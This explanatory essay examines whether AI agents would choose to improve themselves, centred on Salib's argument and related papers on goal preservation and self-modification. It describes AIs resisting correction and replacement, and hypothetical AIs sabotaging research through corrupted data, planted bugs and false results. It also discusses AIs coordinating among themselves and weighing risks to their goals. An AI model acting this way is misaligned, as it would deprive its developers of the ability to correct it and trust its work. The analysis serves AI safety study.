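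Outside help can make self-improvement unnecessary. Bostrom notes that an agent with access to reliable expert advice may have little need for its own intelligence and knowledge. If learning chemistry would take an agent 40 days and getting an answer from a chemist takes one, the agent should ask the chemist unless it expects to have more than 40 questions. In Benson-Tilsen and Soares's model, agents trade and cooperate only as long as this brings them more than taking resources by force or other means, so whether an agent relies on others may also depend on how powerful it already is. According to the LessWrong Wiki, if two AIs have the same goals, the less capable one may even decide to destroy itself so that the other can take over.

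These investments can also make self-improvement worthwhile again. The agent in the table rejected the fifth improvement because it would have taken 160 days. If the agent first spent 60 days tripling its hardware, and could divide the search evenly across the new chips, the improvement would take about 53 days. The agent would then need at least 587 days to recover that time, and it would have 790 days left.

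## Why an AI might decline to improve itself

The calculations that favour self-improvement assume that an improved agent still wants what the original wanted. Peter Salib, a law professor at the University of Houston, questions that assumption in *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve* (2023), which the legal publication Lawfare published in 2024. He accepts that AIs may become able to improve themselves, but thinks most would have good reason not to, because a smarter successor would threaten them in the same way that superhuman AI threatens people.

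### A successor as a threat

Salib's argument has five steps:

1. A highly capable AI could have almost any goal.
2. Whatever its goal, it has uses for resources and for staying switched on, which makes it dangerous to anyone in its way.
3. Nobody yet knows how to make sure that a more capable AI has the goals its maker intended.
4. All this remains true when the maker is itself an AI.
5. So an AI that understands the danger, and cannot yet pass on its own goals, has reason not to build a more capable AI or turn itself into one.

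The first three steps come from the standard argument that advanced AI endangers people, which Salib takes as given. When he writes that an AI "fears" something, he means only that it acts as if it did.

In his simplest example, an AI that makes paper clips builds a more powerful AI to collect steel. The steel collector starts taking apart the hardware that the first AI runs on, and destroys the first AI when it tries to intervene. Giving the successor the same goal may not prevent conflict. If each AI's goal counts only the paper clips it makes itself, the two compete for metal, and the successor is better at getting it.

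The first AI could instead give both systems a shared objective, or retrain itself rather than build a second system. Salib thinks the danger remains, because training can give a system goals that differ from its written objective. Suppose training rewarded the first AI for making paper clips, but it learned to value bending metal. Its successor, trained on the same objective, might discover that casting is faster and learn to value casting. The successor would make more paper clips, but the first AI would consider the metal wasted because it wasn't bent.

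An AI can learn goals that differ from its written objective. Salib describes an experiment in which researchers rewarded an AI for opening chests, each of which needed a key. Keys were always scarce in training, so the AI learned to collect every one. When the researchers gave it twice as many keys as chests, it kept collecting keys it had no use for. An AI could easily copy its written objective into a successor, but its learned goals are harder to copy because they are spread across billions of parameters in a form that nobody can yet read.

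### How much risk is worth taking

The argument establishes a risk, but an agent also has to weigh it against the gain. Suppose an improvement multiplies productivity by m, and there is a probability p that the improved agent produces nothing the original values. Ignoring the time the improvement takes, the original should accept it if:

(1 − p)m > 1, which is the same as p < 1 − 1/m

For a 10 per cent gain, the agent should accept a risk of up to about 9 per cent. For a doubling of productivity the limit is 50 per cent, and for a tenfold gain it is 90 per cent. An AI that wants as many paper clips as possible should therefore take enormous risks with its goals if the improvement is large enough. (The limit is lower if a hostile successor would also undo what the original has already achieved.)

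Small risks can also add up. If each 10 per cent gain carries a 5 per cent risk of changing the agent's goal, every step raises expected output by 4.5 per cent, so the agent should keep going. After 14 steps its expected output is 85 per cent higher, but the chance that it still has its original goal is about 49 per cent.

An agent with a limited goal should be much more careful. If it already has a 95 per cent chance of finishing its task, even perfect ability can add only five percentage points, so it should refuse any improvement that carries more than a 5 per cent risk. Salib's conclusion therefore fits such agents better than the paper clip maximisers in his examples.

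A maximiser might still pause to make the improvement safer. Suppose it has 1,000 days left and can become ten times as productive at a 50 per cent risk. If it improves immediately, its expected output is 5,000 days' work at its current rate. If 100 days of study would cut the risk to 10 per cent, waiting raises this to 8,100. But if another 100 days would only cut the risk to 1 per cent, expected output falls to 7,920, so the agent should go ahead at 10 per cent risk. Salib expects a rational AI to wait until it has solved the problem, but this one would stop waiting once more safety was no longer worth the delay.

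### Which ability comes first

Salib argues that whether an AI declines to improve itself depends on the order in which it gains three abilities: improving itself, recognising the danger, and passing its goals on to a successor. The six possible orders produce three patterns.

| Order of abilities | What the AI does | Salib's initial rating of the danger to people |
|---|---|---|
| It recognises the danger first | Waits until it can pass on its goals | Low |
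| It can improve itself, then recognises the danger, then can pass on its goals | Improves for a while, then pauses | Moderate |
| It can pass on its goals before it recognises the danger | Improves as soon as it can, without pausing | High |

He considers the first pattern by far the most likely. To recognise the danger, an AI must understand that it has goals and that a better system might have different ones. He argues that deliberate self-improvement requires this understanding plus expert knowledge of machine learning. Passing on goals should be harder still, since most ways of building a capable AI would not give it the intended goals. People fit this ranking. Most can follow the argument about AI risk, few can advance the state of the art in AI, and none has solved alignment.

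Salib therefore predicts that progress will level off for a time when AI reaches roughly human ability, at least if the AIs get to decide. He also thinks the dangerous orders have an upside. If aligning an AI turned out to be easier than improving one, people could probably align AI too, since they can already improve it.

The weak point in Salib's argument is the claim that self-improvement requires an AI to understand its own goals. The Darwin Gödel Machine chooses its rewrites by test score, which would work just as well if the system did not understand its goals. Salib considers improvement by chance variation less reliable than deliberate research, and he excludes tool-like systems that people use to improve AI. This keeps his argument consistent but leaves out much of the AI-assisted research that companies now do.

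An AI may also recognise a danger without acting on it. Salib reports that GPT-4 could readily explain the argument, including the threat one AI might pose to another. Much more capable models have since done a large share of the work on their successors.

### Improvements that leave the goals alone

Many improvements do not affect an agent's goals. An AI can write itself a better search tool or keep more careful notes without changing its parameters. Weco's AIDE2 makes changes of this kind.

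Salib grants that better hardware carries relatively little risk, but argues that getting it would take many actions in the physical world, perhaps including building a chip factory, which people might notice. He adds that a much faster mind might acquire new priorities, because the outside world would seem very slow to it. But an AI inside a company may need only permission to use more of the company's chips, and neither argument applies to a new software tool. Nobody knows how far an AI could get with such changes alone, but they could take a cautious AI past the plateau that Salib predicts.

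An AI could also copy itself, since an exact copy starts with the same goals. Salib objects that large groups can behave in ways their members do not intend, as companies and governments do. He also expects an AI's goals to refer to the AI itself, because training rewards it for what it does, not what others do. If its goal is "maximise the metal that I bend", each copy is a competitor.

His own account of learned goals weakens this objection. In training, the only bent metal is what the AI bends, so "bend metal myself" and "have bent metal in front of me" earn the same reward, and training could produce either goal. An AI could also reduce the danger by making copies that run for one task and then shut down.

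Salib argues that the problem remains even if the AI modifies itself and the result counts as the same agent. The decision depends on whether the later system will pursue the AI's present goals, and retraining can change those goals.

AIs may be better able than people to solve the transfer problem. An AI could keep a frozen copy of itself, give the copy and the retrained version the same thousand decisions, and go back to the copy if their choices differed too much. People cannot do this with their own minds. Salib's concern about unreadable goals still partly applies, because a successor might behave as expected in every test and differently afterwards.

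AI systems have already begun to work on the closely related problem of getting a weaker model to supervise a stronger one. Anthropic's agents far outperformed two human researchers at this task. The agents' method did not transfer cleanly to full-scale models, so it is far from a solution, but the result suggests that alignment research may not lag as far behind capability research as Salib assumes.

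### Competition and replacement

An AI that prefers not to improve itself may still choose to if it expects its rivals to improve themselves. Salib thinks AIs could escape such a race more easily than people could. They might show one another their code to let each check what the others planned. Exact copies could predict one another's choices. There would also be few AIs able to improve themselves at first, which would make agreement easier.

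He suggests in a footnote that the situation may be closer to what game theorists call a stag hunt than to a true arms race, in which each side does best to build no matter what the others do. In a stag hunt, everyone prefers restraint as long as they trust the others to show it too, so mutual restraint would be stable once established.

These hopes are in tension with the rest of his argument. A successor is dangerous because nobody can read its learned goals, but an agreement based on showing code requires each AI to understand the others' code. Salib acknowledges that this may be hard.

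People are rivals too, since they keep building new models and stop running old ones. Salib argues that this gives AIs a reason to obstruct human research, but it also gives an AI a reason to improve itself. Suppose that an AI has a 50 per cent chance of immediate replacement if it does nothing, and that a 10 per cent improvement would save it. Doing nothing would yield half of its normal output on average, so it should accept a risk to its goals of up to about 55 per cent to improve itself, compared with 9 per cent if it faced no threat of replacement.

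### When a rational agent keeps its goals

Salib's argument depends on the AI protecting its present goals. In *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016) worked out mathematically when an agent would do this. Their agent can change its own goals or behaviour in any way at any time. Its choices depend on how it evaluates the future, and they distinguish three kinds of agent on this basis.

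- A hedonistic agent judges future events by whatever goals it will have then.
- An ignorant agent judges them by its present goals, but predicts the future as if changing itself would not affect what it does.
- A realistic agent judges them by its present goals and correctly predicts how a change would affect its later actions.

One example is a chess program that finds a way to replace its goal of winning with one that counts every outcome as perfect. Suppose a win is worth 1, each game counts 1 per cent less than the one before, and the program wins 60 per cent of its games. Its expected total is then 60 out of 100. The hedonistic agent makes the change because its future self will count every game as a win, for a total of 100. The realistic agent sees that its future self would have no reason to play well. If it would then win only 10 per cent of its games, the change lowers the total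 from 60 to 10 by its current goal, so it refuses.

The ignorant agent sees no difference between the two options, so it may damage itself by accident. Everitt and colleagues prove that if a realistic agent starts out choosing perfectly, it will change itself only in ways that leave it acting perfectly by its original goals. *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) had already proved that an agent would not change its goals if it modified itself only for a strict gain. Everitt and colleagues extend the result to agents that may also make changes with no gain.

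This supports Salib's claim that a certain kind of agent would guard its goals, but it doesn't show that the agent would refuse to become smarter. The agent in the proof already chooses perfectly, so its judgement can't improve. It could still accept a change that sped up its calculations without altering its choices.

One of the paper's warnings is closer to Salib's conclusion. If designers build an agent whose goals change as it learns, a realistic version of it would want to become an agent that no longer learns. It would give up a source of improvement to protect its current goals, and it would resist its designers' attempts to correct them.

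### When the agent makes mistakes

Real agents do not choose perfectly. Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak (2020), in *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify*, studied what happens if each choice can fall short of the best one by a small amount, ε. They measured how much value the agent could lose, compared with an agent that had not modified itself, from step t onwards. In the worst case the loss is:

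ε / γ^(t−1), up to a maximum of 1/(1 − γ)

Here γ is the weight that the agent gives to each step compared with the one before. If γ is 0.99, the most the agent can achieve is 100. If ε is 0.1, a thousandth of that maximum, the possible loss doubles about every 69 steps and reaches the full 100 after about 690 steps.

The loss grows because of discounting. At the first step, losing everything after step 690 counts as a loss of only 0.1, so an agent that tolerates errors of that size might accept a modification that eventually ruins it. With heavier discounting (γ = 0.9) and an error of the same relative size, the possible loss becomes total sooner, after about 66 steps.

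Mistaken beliefs are less dangerous in this model. If the agent optimises perfectly but its goals are off by 0.001 a step, it can lose at most 0.2 out of 100. The loss doesn't keep growing over time because the agent never makes a modification that looks bad by its own nearly correct standards.

Tětek and colleagues describe worst cases and do not claim that every imperfect agent would deteriorate this badly. They also assume that the agent has unlimited power to modify itself and that no one is there to correct it. Their result gives an imperfect agent a reason to modify itself rarely, which supports Salib's argument, but the same imperfection may keep the agent from acting on that reason. They warn of agents that accept bad modifications, whereas Salib expects agents to refuse them.

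### Doubts about convergent goals

Bostrom and Omohundro expected most agents to seek self-improvement because it is useful for most goals. The philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow objects, much as Kruel did, that something useful may not be worth pursuing. In *Instrumental Divergence*, he writes that a billion dollars would help him achieve his aims, but he does not value the money more than the time it would take to earn.

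Gallow then asks what a perfectly rational agent would choose if its desires were drawn at random from all possible desires. He finds biases towards keeping its present desires, leaving less to chance, and having more choices later, but no bias towards improving its own intelligence. Together, the first two biases suggest that such an agent would turn down a risky improvement, much as Salib predicts.

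However, the result depends on the agent's desires being random. People train AI systems to do particular kinds of work, and an agent that wants to do difficult work well has more use for intelligence than one that wants an arbitrary arrangement of the world. Gallow grants that training might make some desires more likely, but sets the point aside. The bias towards more choices could also favour self-improvement when a smarter agent has more options.

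Thorstad, who criticised the growth assumptions behind an intelligence explosion, raises a similar objection about power in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026). He observes that agents have several goals at once. He would find money useful, for example, but would not rob a bank, because he also values fairness and other people's welfare. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) makes the same point about self-preservation, that what helps one goal may not help the whole set. By extension, an AI that wants to finish a task and stay within its instructions might decline an unauthorised improvement, even if the improvement carried no risk to its goals.

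Thorstad also criticises a proof by Alexander Turner and colleagues that, for most possible goals, an agent tends to keep its options open. Someone might use it to argue that an AI would improve itself to have more options. Thorstad imagines adding a "Dreamland" to the agent's world, a network of harmless states, such as counting sheep, that the agent can never leave. If Dreamland is big enough, the same proof implies that most agents would go there. Counting an agent's options is therefore little help in predicting what that agent would choose.

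Southan, Ward and Semler (2025) offer a third criticism in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*. They challenge the premise that Salib and Gallow share, arguing that a rational agent need not preserve its goals. An agent that stops wanting stamps will collect fewer of them, but by then it has no goal that requires stamps, so it never fails to take the necessary means to a goal it has at the time. If they are right, an AI need not refuse an improvement just because it could lose its goals.

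An agent deciding whether to change its goals still has its current ones, and can see that the change would make those harder to achieve. Everitt and colleagues' realistic agent would refuse for this reason, whether or not philosophers would call accepting irrational. The practical question is whether real AI systems choose this way.

### From explanations to choices

Conversations with language models are weak evidence about whether an AI would decline to improve itself. When Thorstad told GPT-4o to imagine that it was a superintelligent computer whose only aim was to cure cancer as fast as possible, it listed sensible strategies. He then asked whether it would infect everyone with tumours to speed up the research, and it refused on moral grounds. Like the explanations Salib got from GPT-4, this shows that a model can state the relevant reasons, but not what it would do if it had a real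 opportunity to become more capable.

The experiment with keys and chests recorded behaviour, but the AI had no option to change itself. A direct test would give a model a long task and let it either keep its present parameters or hand over to a more capable version. Researchers could vary the size of the gain and the risk that the new version would have different goals. They could then measure how often the model handed over and compare the results with the limit of 1 − 1/m.

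The test would also need a condition in which the model believed the change was real, since it might answer a hypothetical question differently. A refusal could still have several causes. To separate concern for its goals from obedience, researchers could tell the model in some trials that its developers wanted the improvement, and in others that they had no preference.

### Who makes the decision

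AI research can currently improve AI without any AI wanting to improve itself. Companies choose the research, assign it to their models and decide whether to train a successor. By August 2026 Claude led about a quarter of Anthropic's AI research and development under human supervision, and it did not need the goal of becoming smarter to do this work.

Salib acknowledges this possibility, warning that people could push AI to superhuman levels without any self-improving AI, perhaps by running millions of human-level copies and letting them coordinate. His argument concerns AIs that act on their own goals, so even if it is correct, it does not imply that progress will level off.

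The company's decision also differs from the AI's. If a successor serves customers better but has different goals, the company gains, while the present model may lose everything it values. The company has its own reasons to worry about a model's goals, and such worries can slow development, as when OpenAI paused after its agents attacked Hugging Face. But the company has no reason to preserve the old model's goals for their own sake.

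If a model openly refused to do AI research, its developer could retrain it or use another model. Salib himself expects developers to discard systems that show signs of cheating on their rewards early in training. Developers would probably treat refusals the same way. Over time, this would favour models that do the research, whatever their own preferences might have been.

Hidden resistance would be harder to deal with. Salib imagines AIs that corrupt researchers' data, add bugs to their code or produce false results that lead to dead ends. A company that relied on AI both to run experiments and to check them might take a long time to notice, and until it did, it would get less progress for its research spending.
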